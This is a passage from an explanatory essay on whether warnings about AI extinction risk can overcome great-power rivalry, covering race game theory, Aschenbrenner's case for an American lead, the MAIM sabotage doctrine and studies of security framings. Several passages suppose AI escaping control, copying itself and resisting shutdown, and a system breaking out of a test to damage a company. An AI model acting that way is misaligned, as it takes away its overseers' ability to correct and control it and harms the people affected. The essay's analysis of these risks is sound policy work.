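Competition makes stopping harder. A company that stays on its rung gives up the money and still dies if another company reaches the top. Each safe step may also make the climbers overconfident. Rendall recalls that NASA officials worried less and less about small flaws in the space shuttle after many successful flights, until the *Challenger* disaster of 1986.

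The ladder is a harsher version of the Collingridge dilemma. With most technologies, people learn about the harm when it is difficult but still possible to act, whereas on the ladder they get proof only when it is too late. This assumes that the lower rungs give no useful warning, which is one of the main points that optimists about AI dispute.

#### A single passage or a lasting danger

Rendall is more tentative about AI than about nuclear weapons, partly because the two may pose different kinds of risk. Bostrom distinguishes between a "state risk", which grows the longer people stay in a dangerous condition, and a "transition risk", which they face while passing from one condition to another. Nuclear deterrence is a state risk. Many people regard superintelligence as a transition risk because they think the worst would be over once researchers had made it reliably follow human intentions.

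Rendall doubts that this would be so simple. He cites the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung, who argue that making AI safe may be a long and untidy process with no single moment of success. He compares it to curing all disease rather than just polio. Even a successful solution might not last, and people could then face a moderate risk from AI in each period and a high risk overall, much as they do with nuclear weapons.

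If AI is a lasting danger, leaders can keep postponing action, as Rendall's second mechanism predicts. If the danger has to be survived only once, they have fewer chances to delay, but national securitization may become even more attractive, because a government could hope to get through it before its rivals and then be permanently safe.

### Which steps need a rival

The claim that great-power rivalry will defeat the warnings combines several steps, and only some of them involve great powers at all.

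| Step in the argument | Nuclear weapons | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about the danger early on | Needs no rival | Needs no rival |
| Powerful groups come to depend on the technology | Mostly needs a rival, since armed forces are the main users | Mostly needs no rival, since businesses and consumers use it too |
| The technology seems to bring benefits now | Needs a rival to deter | Needs a rival only for the military benefits |
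| Leaders leave the danger to their successors | Needs no rival | Needs no rival |
| A government that wants to stop is afraid to do so alone | Needs a rival | Needs a rival |

AI would therefore be hard to restrain even if only one country could build it. Rendall's other example, a scheme to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, could also go wrong without any rivalry between countries. If it worked, governments might go on burning fossil fuels, and temperatures could soar when a war or pandemic eventually interrupted the spraying.

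A government can order every company in its country to stop advancing their AI at the same time, but no authority above states can order them all to stop. Lewis-Jones blames the failure to securitize humanity partly on this lack of authority. A government that restrains its own companies has to worry about companies elsewhere, so fear of a rival can turn a difficult problem of regulation into one that no single state can solve.

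Better relations between Washington and Beijing may be necessary but would probably not be enough. Rendall says the United States rejected even modest reforms of the international order at the end of the Cold War, when it had little to fear from Moscow. The pessimistic view is strongest as a claim that several obstacles reinforce one another. Its defenders' evidence does not show that rivalry alone explains the failures.

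### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

The comparison depends heavily on how soon a catastrophe might come. Each generation can leave the nuclear danger to the next because the risk in any year seems small. Some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe within a decade or two. A yearly risk of 10% would mean a 57% chance of disaster over two presidential terms. A president who believed that figure would have a selfish reason to act, so Rendall's second mechanism works only while leaders think the risk is much lower or much more distant.

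Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in whom they threaten. A nuclear weapon in storage mostly endangers other people, and its owner can reasonably hope to control when it is used. An AI that escaped control would also threaten the country that built it, so winning the race might bring no advantage. For rivalry to defeat the warnings, leaders must doubt that AI would escape control or think they can manage the risk better than their rivals.

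Halting the development of more powerful AI might also be easier than nuclear disarmament today, because existing AI systems could stay in use, while the nuclear powers would have to destroy weapons they already rely on. The contrast with 1946 is smaller, because the scientists were then also asking governments to forgo weapons that mostly did not exist yet.

### What would count against the pessimistic view

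The clearest counterexample would be an agreement in which the United States or China limited its own most advanced AI, expected to lose some advantage by doing so, and let the other side check that it had complied. The agreement would have to come while the two countries still saw each other as serious rivals. A joint promise to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists would be much weaker evidence, since each government would want that for its own safety anyway.

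Motives would still be hard to judge. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, may be the nearest historical precedent. He made large concessions to the West partly out of deep concern about nuclear war but also, as Rendall notes, in response to economic problems. To show that a warning about humanity had made the difference, an AI agreement would have to go further than economic trouble or ordinary self-interest could explain.

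Rendall's argument about lock-in needs a separate test, and a single country could provide it. If a government withdrew a profitable, widely used form of AI because of a forecast, before any disaster, it would have overcome both of his mechanisms. A few years without such a step would prove little, since the ozone agreement took thirteen years.

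## The case that AI is different enough to break the pattern

Someone can accept that rivalry defeated the plan to control the atomic bomb and still expect warnings about AI to do better. The usual argument is that the bomb and climate change had features that AI lacks. Gideon Futerman, a researcher at the University of Oxford, described several of these differences in a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner that drew on Sears's theory, and other writers have since added more. The differences are largely independent, so some could matter even if others do not.

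### Private companies that admitted the danger

In 1946 the American government owned the atomic bomb and the factories that made it, so any limit on the weapon would also have limited the government. The officials who ran the project had their own reasons to refuse. Today private companies build the most powerful AI systems. Governments often restrain private companies, such as banks and drug makers, and few officials would lose power if AI companies had to stop building these systems.

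AI companies also can't easily deny that their product is dangerous, because the heads of several leading ones have said in writing that it endangers humanity. Oil companies had never told the public this about their own product, which is partly why they could spend decades casting doubt on climate science. Futerman thinks the AI companies' admissions make it harder for them to move the danger back into ordinary politics. In 2023, the Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen that Nelson Mandela founded, cited the admissions as a reason not to let the industry regulate itself.

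But a company's leaders can admit that the danger is real without committing to much, and can add that a foreign rival would handle it worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the story of a race with China, and compares this to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat because they stood to gain. A government that came to see AI as decisive could also take over the leading projects from private companies, and the people asking for restraint might then lose their influence, as the atomic scientists did.

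### A halt that most people would hardly notice

Stopping climate change means replacing much of the world's energy, transport and industry over several decades, and no single step ends the danger. Futerman argues that a moratorium on more powerful AI would be much simpler. A government could order it at once, and it would directly affect far fewer people, since households would not have to replace cars or boilers.

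The moratorium would also begin before the weapon exists, so neither side would have to disarm first, the issue that divided the two governments over the Baruch Plan. Futerman adds that if advanced AI proves ten or a hundred times more expensive than Aschenbrenner expected, only a huge government programme could pay for it. Governments could then stop by not spending money they may never have wanted to spend.

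One good reply is that losses can be politically harder to impose on a few people than on many, because the few know exactly what they would lose and can pay lobbyists to prevent it. Another is that a halt also gives up benefits that nobody can see yet, such as medicines that AI might have helped to discover. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a critic at the American Enterprise Institute who says that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

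Halting AI may well cost less than building a new energy system, but the climate comparison can also suggest that AI will be harder to act on. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, notes that forty years of climate policy have produced the Paris Agreement, net-zero commitments and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, while people barely take the danger from AI seriously.

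The Collingridge dilemma may also be worse between states. The political scientist Florian Rabitz argues that states find it especially hard to regulate a new technology together, because they are uncertain about its effects and differ widely in their ability to develop it. If he is right, states are least able to agree on a halt early on, when it would be easiest to carry out.

### Few builders, at sites that satellites can see

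The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme behind civilian laboratories for well over a decade. Superintelligence would be harder to build in secret, at least with current methods, because it would need vast numbers of specialised chips in the world's largest data centres. Only a few companies and countries could attempt it, so only those few would have to agree to stop.

*The Manhattan Trap*, which Futerman wrote with Corin Katzke, connects this to research on why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. This is easiest when they can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology has not yet spread through the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, since the same model can be used for both military and civilian work. Katzke and Futerman think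 a project to build superintelligence could meet both. Satellites could spot its data centres without revealing anything a rival could not already see, and a country could keep its military AI in other buildings.

They concede in a footnote that control would become harder if companies could train such a system across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A more immediate problem is that satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so a treaty would also need inspectors or monitoring devices. The scarcity of chips may make an agreement possible for some years without making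 it permanent.

### A danger within leaders' own terms

Leaders have left the dangers of nuclear war and climate change to their successors, but they may not be able to do the same with AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many researchers now expect this within a decade. An American president elected in 2028 could serve until January 2037, so if the shorter forecast is right, that president might have to deal with the consequences while in office.

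A short deadline does not necessarily rule out diplomacy. Futerman points out that governments drafted and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year, although they failed to agree on it. A temporary pause could also give governments more time to negotiate a permanent agreement.

But rapid progress makes superintelligence more attractive as well as more frightening. A president who believes that American companies could build it in four years will probably believe that Chinese companies could do it in five. Elections may also encourage governments to delay regulation even on this timescale, since a government that restrains a popular industry could lose office before anyone knows whether it was right. And leaders who have never seen anything like superintelligence may keep treating it as science fiction until very late.

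### Accidents that people can see

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the absence of nuclear war since 1945 has made people complacent. AI could be different because it can go wrong on a small scale first. If a system breaks out of a test and damages a real company, the public and politicians have something definite to worry about. Such an incident also draws attention to the technology as the threat, whereas a foreign missile test draws attention to the foreign country. Incidents of this kind had intensified the debate over regulation by September 2026, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

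To have this effect, an accident must be bad enough to change minds and mild enough to survive, and nobody can arrange that. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". People can also draw other lessons from an accident. The company that suffered the damage may just buy better security, while a defence ministry may conclude that it needs the same capability. After several accidents without disaster, people may even decide that the problem is manageable.

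### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman instead start from the beliefs of people who want to race, and try to show that those beliefs are reasons not to.

The case for racing needs two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If both are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, a country that tries to win has to get past three dangers:

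1. **War.** If spies can steal the technology, the leader's advantage soon disappears. If they cannot, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
2. **Loss of control.** A lead is only likely to be decisive if AI improves so suddenly that others have no time to catch up. The engineers would then have very little time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it.
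3. **Dictatorship.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier.

A country could therefore win the race and still lose its security or its democracy. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with the payoffs below for two players, the United States and China. Higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
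|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **The United States races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

With these payoffs, each country does best by copying the other. If the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10 and racing is worth 2, but if the other side races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, unlike the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

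The numbers also show how much trust the two countries would need. Let *p* be the probability, in the American government's view, that China is holding back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when

10*p* > 1 + *p*

that is, when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even quite imperfect inspections could support an agreement.

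The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for a country that races alone. If that payoff were 9, the government would need to be more than 50% sure that the other side would hold back. If it were above 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe the contest this way in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Much of the disagreement is about how good victory would be, which depends on how likely the three dangers are.

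#### Whether defeat is as bad as extinction

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how rivals' doubts about each other could still produce a race. Suppose the American government is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The government will then build the system because that seems less risky than holding back. An agreement will change its mind only by lowering its estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence to below 10%.

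The third of these beliefs may be the most important. Roussel and colleagues examine it with a model of two countries that can either race or pause for safety. They score a safe victory as 1 and a complete defeat by the rival as 0, and let *C* stand for how far below 0 a country ranks an AI catastrophe. A system that comes out of racing has a 15% chance of causing one. For two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and expect the winner to take everything, their formulas give these results:

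| How bad leaders think a catastrophe would be | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| *C* below about 1.6 | Both race |
| *C* between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| *C* above about 8.9 | Both pause, even without trust |

A leader who considers foreign domination as bad as human extinction has a *C* of 0, and so races. Some Americans expressed a similar attitude during the Cold War with the slogan "Better dead than Red". By contrast, a leader who thinks the gap between defeat and extinction is ten times the gap between victory and defeat would pause even if the rival did not.

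Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes restraint easier. When Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty in the model, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. This supports the worry that rapid progress could make a race more likely, since progress removes that doubt while also making the warnings more believable.

The model is probably too pessimistic about a lasting ban. In the model, a pause only delays superintelligence and makes it safer, so one country still wins in the end. If a ban held, no country would win, so none would have to fear another's victory. But the model includes only two countries, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a pause harder to sustain.

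### Two proposals for governments

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. He makes this case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by RUSI, a London defence institute. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which is a tool, a superintelligent system could copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries for a worldwide ban.

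Britain is not one of Sears's great powers, and most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. A British ban would have some direct effect, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it would be valuable mainly as an example. Browne's claim about states' interests also holds only if every important government believes that control is impossible, and a leader who trusts their engineers may see a great deal to gain.

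In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) take a more hopeful view of history than Sears did. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once led the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. They argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, Robinson called through The Elders for binding global rules to replace voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries.

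These precedents are encouraging, but they required less of the great powers than a ban on superintelligence would. The main nuclear treaties let the great powers keep their arsenals. Controlling an infectious disease is a case of positive linkage.

### Which claims evidence could settle

Most of the claimed differences lead to predictions that people can check without waiting for a catastrophe.

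| Claimed difference | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have admitted the danger | Lawmakers cite the admissions when they pass binding limits | Companies repeat the warnings while defeating such limits |
| A halt would cost few people much | Politicians who support a halt keep their seats | Investors and customers organise against it |
| Few builders, at visible sites | The best systems go on needing the largest data centres | Small groups soon match them with ordinary hardware |
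| The danger is close | Leaders who expect superintelligence soon seek limits | The same leaders spend more on getting it first |
| Accidents are visible | New limits on development follow within a year or two | Governments only order better security |

The Manhattan Trap argument is harder to test, because it depends on what leaders privately believe about defeat, extinction and each other. Their public statements are poor evidence, since a government that plans to race also has reason to talk about restraint. A government's offer to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would be better evidence, because making that offer would be a serious risk if it intended to cheat.

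## The cases for national security framing and for ordinary regulation

Most of the arguments so far assume that it would be good for governments to treat AI as a threat to all of humanity. Some writers think governments should instead treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. Others think that AI needs careful regulation and that talk of emergency will do more harm than good. If either group is right, the failure of macrosecuritization might do humanity little harm.

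### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The 165-page essay predicts that companies will build superintelligence before the end of the decade. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins with military power. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks, although the two armies were similar in size. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

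He expects superintelligent systems to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a two-year lead would equal at least 20 years of ordinary research, and he thinks it would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. He also thinks China could catch up, because it can make adequate chips, builds power stations much faster than the United States does, and could use spies to steal the most important algorithms from poorly guarded American companies.

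Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments will take the danger seriously only when they believe superintelligence is close, and that by then they will also believe that whoever builds it first will dominate the others. Each government would be tempted to "break out" of the treaty by secretly restarting work, and would fear that its rival was about to do the same.

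Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which could survive some cheating because both arsenals stayed large. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds another 100. It is 10% ahead, but the other can still retaliate. If both had agreed to have no warheads at all, the same 100 would give the cheat a monopoly. He thinks a halt to AI would be as fragile as total nuclear disarmament, because a few months of secret work could be enough to win.

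Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. If it were two years ahead, it could stop for six months at the most dangerous moment to make sure that it could control them, and it would still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same stop would put it four months behind. Once its victory was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner compares this to American offers of civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb.

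He shares many of the fears behind the extinction warnings. In his closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he admits that people cannot yet fully control the systems they are about to build, but he thinks the risks are manageable and dismisses calls for an indefinite pause. In his view, the failure of the warnings would be no loss, and their success might even be harmful if it led the United States to give up its lead while China carried on. His argument depends on the American government getting a long lead and then using it to be careful.

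### Futerman's reply

In a 2024 reply, Gideon Futerman applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China, and only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner says he cares about freedom for everyone, not only about American power. Futerman thinks this makes little practical difference, because each side in the Cold War also believed its victory would be good for the whole world.

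The counts are a rough measure. A search for "humanity" misses Aschenbrenner's references to "mankind" and "self-destruction". Mentioning national security constantly also doesn't make an essay wrong about it.

Futerman's more serious charge is that the essay helps create the race it predicts. A government that believes its survival depends on superintelligence will pay for an enormous secret project, and its rivals will respond. Aschenbrenner likens his own circle to the physicists Leo Szilard, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller. Futerman points out that Szilard and Oppenheimer later tried and failed to make the bomb safer, while Teller helped spread false claims about Soviet capabilities in the 1980s.

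He also doubts that a government would use a lead to slow down. American scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but the work went on after the German project had failed. In the late 1950s many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead. Officials who think the nation will die if it falls behind struggle to decide that their lead is large enough. Aschenbrenner's plan requires them to be alarmed enough to win the race and then to relax at the right moment.

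Two examples from one country cannot show how often leads go unused. The Baruch Plan is a partial counterexample, because the United States proposed it, with conditions, during its nuclear monopoly. But it is also a bad precedent for the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, as a country might well do if it still thinks it can catch up.

Futerman did not answer the argument about breakout in his essay. He later acknowledged missing the passage and called the instability of agreements the strongest argument against his own position. He answered that states which mainly want security may prefer a stable balance to a race, a point he and Corin Katzke developed in *The Manhattan Trap*.

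Much of the disagreement depends on their point that a lead is decisive only if AI improves very suddenly. If progress is gradual, cheating on a treaty brings less advantage and the treaty is easier to keep, but a lead is also worth less. Aschenbrenner's arguments against a treaty and for racing therefore both depend on sudden improvement, and someone who rejects that assumption has much less reason to accept either.

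Some of Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have already gone wrong. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the essay with later events and finds it more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten its control of the technology as the stakes became clear, but it made commercial deals and loosened some export controls. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who feared that the essay would start a national crash programme, but it is bad for Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs a government that protects its lead.

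### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different national security strategy, meant to prevent anyone from winning. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the May 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems.

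They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the very abilities that it would forbid, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. They also reject an American crash programme, which would be too big to hide and which rivals would not simply watch. They expect a standoff instead, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would work as follows:

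1. A state starts a project that could give it dominance through superintelligence.
2. Its rivals find out. If the project succeeds, they will be at that state's mercy, and if its engineers lose control, everyone will be in danger. The rivals have good reason to stop it in either case.
3. They begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort.
4. Because every government expects this response, none starts such a project.

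Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They want governments to make that situation more stable, for example by agreeing on how far each step of retaliation may go. States could then develop more powerful AI later, slowly and under close supervision.

Katzke and Futerman see the same threat of attack as a reason a race could end in war. Whether the threat prevents the race or starts a war depends largely on what governments can find out about one another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it, and is fairly hopeful that governments could improve both abilities. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is more doubtful that a state could tell when its rival was getting close to superintelligence.

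Nuclear deterrence has an advantage here. It threatens punishment for an attack, which nobody could overlook, whereas MAIM has to stop a project that is still unfinished and may look like ordinary commercial research. Suppose that one in ten large AI projects is a real bid for dominance. A spy agency recognises 90% of the real bids but also raises the alarm about 20% of the harmless projects. The chance that an alarm is correct is

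(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

A government that acted on every alarm would attack two harmless projects for each dangerous one. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever harmless projects greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns of extinction from AI, compares the proposal with the usual conditions for successful deterrence. These include a clear red line and a believable threat against anyone who crosses it. MIRI finds that MAIM does not yet meet the conditions for stability.

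*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would help by slowing both sides down, whereas in a race each tries to speed up. But it also warns that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, and a mistake would be far more dangerous. The two national security strategies are also hard to combine, because Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to be almost impossible to penetrate, while MAIM works best when rivals can still get in and sabotage them covertly.

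Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a rival's bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. That is reasonable if the rival is making such a bid, but it doesn't justify bombing a harmless data centre by mistake.

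If MAIM worked, nobody would build superintelligence for a time, even though each government had acted only in its own interest. Macrosecuritization would have failed, but humanity would still be safer. That failure could still leave humanity at risk, because the standoff would have to hold year after year, as nuclear deterrence does. An agreement with inspections would give governments better information, making them less likely to attack by mistake. So even someone who trusts deterrence might want the warnings to succeed.

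### Two vocabularies in American documents

People who favor ordinary regulation worry that framing AI as a national security issue will displace it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival, so that almost any limit on AI companies looks reckless. It cites the companies' submissions to the American government's 2025 AI plan, including one in which Amazon wrote that technological dynamism and open markets would best serve the country's security.

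Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells looked for such framings in 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added more after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

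Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found two quite different vocabularies in government documents. The contrast is clearest between the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, and President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The table shows each code's share of all codings in a document.

| Code | Commission report, 2019 | Executive order, 2023 |
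|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Militarization was about three times as common as regulation in the commission's report. It was even more common in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, at 43.7%. In the executive order, regulation was almost 13 times as common as militarization. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, did not treat AI as a security matter.

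Across all the texts, "adversary" appeared together with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" only once. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization". American writers who feared a catastrophe apparently discussed how to control AI, while those who feared an enemy discussed armed force.

Most of the scientific and technical texts argued on behalf of humanity as a whole. Two exceptions among the expert texts were *Situational Awareness* and Project 2025, a conservative programme for government that wanted the United States to stop helping China with AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's statement as threat-based because it compares AI with nuclear war. This classification is debatable because the one-sentence statement asks governments to make preventing extinction a priority but names no extraordinary measure. They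 classify three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists, as risk-based because these call for international governance without emergency powers.

#### What 25 texts can show

The study is good evidence that both vocabularies exist in Washington. It cannot show how common each is, because the authors chose the texts and another 25 might have given a different balance. This selection especially affects the finding about scientists, since three of the texts come from one series of meetings and the organisations behind the clearest examples exist largely to warn about AI. Texts from university engineering departments would probably have contained fewer references to humanity.

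The difference between the two government documents is also hard to interpret, because their year, their purpose or the president in office could explain it. A commission on national security will naturally write about armed forces. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider whether the first Trump administration favored threats and the Biden administration favored risks, but they call the evidence inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's executive orders on AI was fairly mild.

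Word counts also provide little evidence of whether any audience accepted what speakers said. The sample is entirely American, so it leaves out the Chinese government, whose agreement any worldwide limit would need.

### The case for ordinary regulation

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to manage AI as a continuing risk and eventually to make it part of normal politics. They fear that talk of threats will draw money and attention away from other problems and let states expand their powers without good reason. They also think rivals can agree more easily on shared safety standards than on emergency measures, since standards do not require anyone to name an enemy.

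They do not reject national security altogether, because they care most about which measures a government takes. Safeguards that one country adopts against AI-assisted bioweapons would protect other countries too, an example of positive linkage. Even a measure aimed at a rival can have wider benefits. If Washington makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, those models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. But a government that mainly wants to beat its rival will spend more on the race and take less care.

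Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use Biden's executive order as their main example of what normal politics can do. They compare its requirement that companies report on how they trained and tested their most powerful models to what governments already expect of drug makers and airlines. But this seemingly routine regulation depended on a security law. The White House based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president special powers over industry for national defence. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

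Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point out a limit to their argument. They think a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain level of ability would probably require securitization first. So if reporting duties and safety tests are enough, the extinction warnings can fail without much harm, but if safety requires governments to control who may build the most powerful systems, their failure is a serious loss even by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's reasoning.

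Which of these is true depends on how AI goes wrong. Airlines became very safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules afterwards. The same method could work for AI systems that cause limited harm, but not for the kind of accident that people who warn of extinction have in mind, because nobody would survive it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that risk management can also make people feel permanently insecure and lead them to accept the danger as normal. Uchaev and Kvartalnov described much the same response among officials who learned to live with nuclear weapons. With AI, a regulator could publish a careful report on extinction risk every year while companies continued to increase that risk.

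### Who would speak for humanity

Hobson and Corry raise an objection that would apply even if all the warnings were accurate. They argue that "humanity" has never been a neutral word. Some peoples were once excluded from it as "savages", and liberal states have justified wars as a way to protect human life. People also differ greatly in how much they contribute to a danger and how badly it would hurt them. Whoever speaks for the whole species can hide those differences and gets to decide what may be done on everyone's behalf. Hobson and Corry fear this would create a global security elite that worked within the existing hierarchy of states and extended it.

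Under a worldwide limit on superintelligence, the countries with the best chips and the largest spy agencies could easily end up doing most of the monitoring. They might exempt their own military projects, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear powers. Countries that built advanced AI could also be inspecting countries that had no part in building it.

But the national security strategies are at least as vulnerable to this objection. Aschenbrenner wants an American-led alliance to win the race and then set the rules for the rest of the world. Under MAIM, the few states that can sabotage a foreign data centre would decide which projects were too dangerous to continue. If governments do nothing, a handful of companies will make these decisions for everyone.

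Hobson and Corry's argument is therefore more useful for designing a limit than for opposing one. It would matter a great deal whether small countries could inspect large ones and whether the emergency powers expired. If a moratorium mainly protected the lead of the states that enforced it, most of the world might have little reason to regret its failure, unless it was also the only thing preventing a catastrophe.

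## Whether AI company leaders can speak credibly for humanity's survival

Few politicians can judge for themselves whether AI might kill everyone, so much depends on whom they trust. Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure requires a speaker with a reasonable claim to legitimacy. Many of the best-known speakers on AI risk build and sell the technology. Most of the atomic scientists warned the public after they had built the bomb, and they had no customers, whereas the heads of AI companies warned about systems that did not exist yet while raising money to build them.

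### The letter and the statement of 2023

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote the letter's warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, and no leading company paused as the letter asked.

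Two months later the heads of those three companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, did sign a statement from the Center for AI Safety. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Two co-founders of xAI also signed, but Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not.

The three men would not support a six-month pause, but they signed a statement that compared the risk from AI with nuclear war. The obvious explanation is that the letter would have required them to give something up and the statement did not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives another explanation, that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.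 This reason is coherent, but it would be more persuasive if he had given it as prominently at the time.

### From licences to "disastrous"

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI systems and have outsiders audit them. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Early in 2023 he had also described the worst outcome as "lights out for all of us", but in a 2025 essay he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable".

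Sam Altman may have changed his mind about licensing because millions of people had used ChatGPT for two years without a catastrophe. But OpenAI had also become a much bigger business, with more to lose from a licensing system. A senator who remembered the first hearing had little way to tell which of these explained his testimony at the second.

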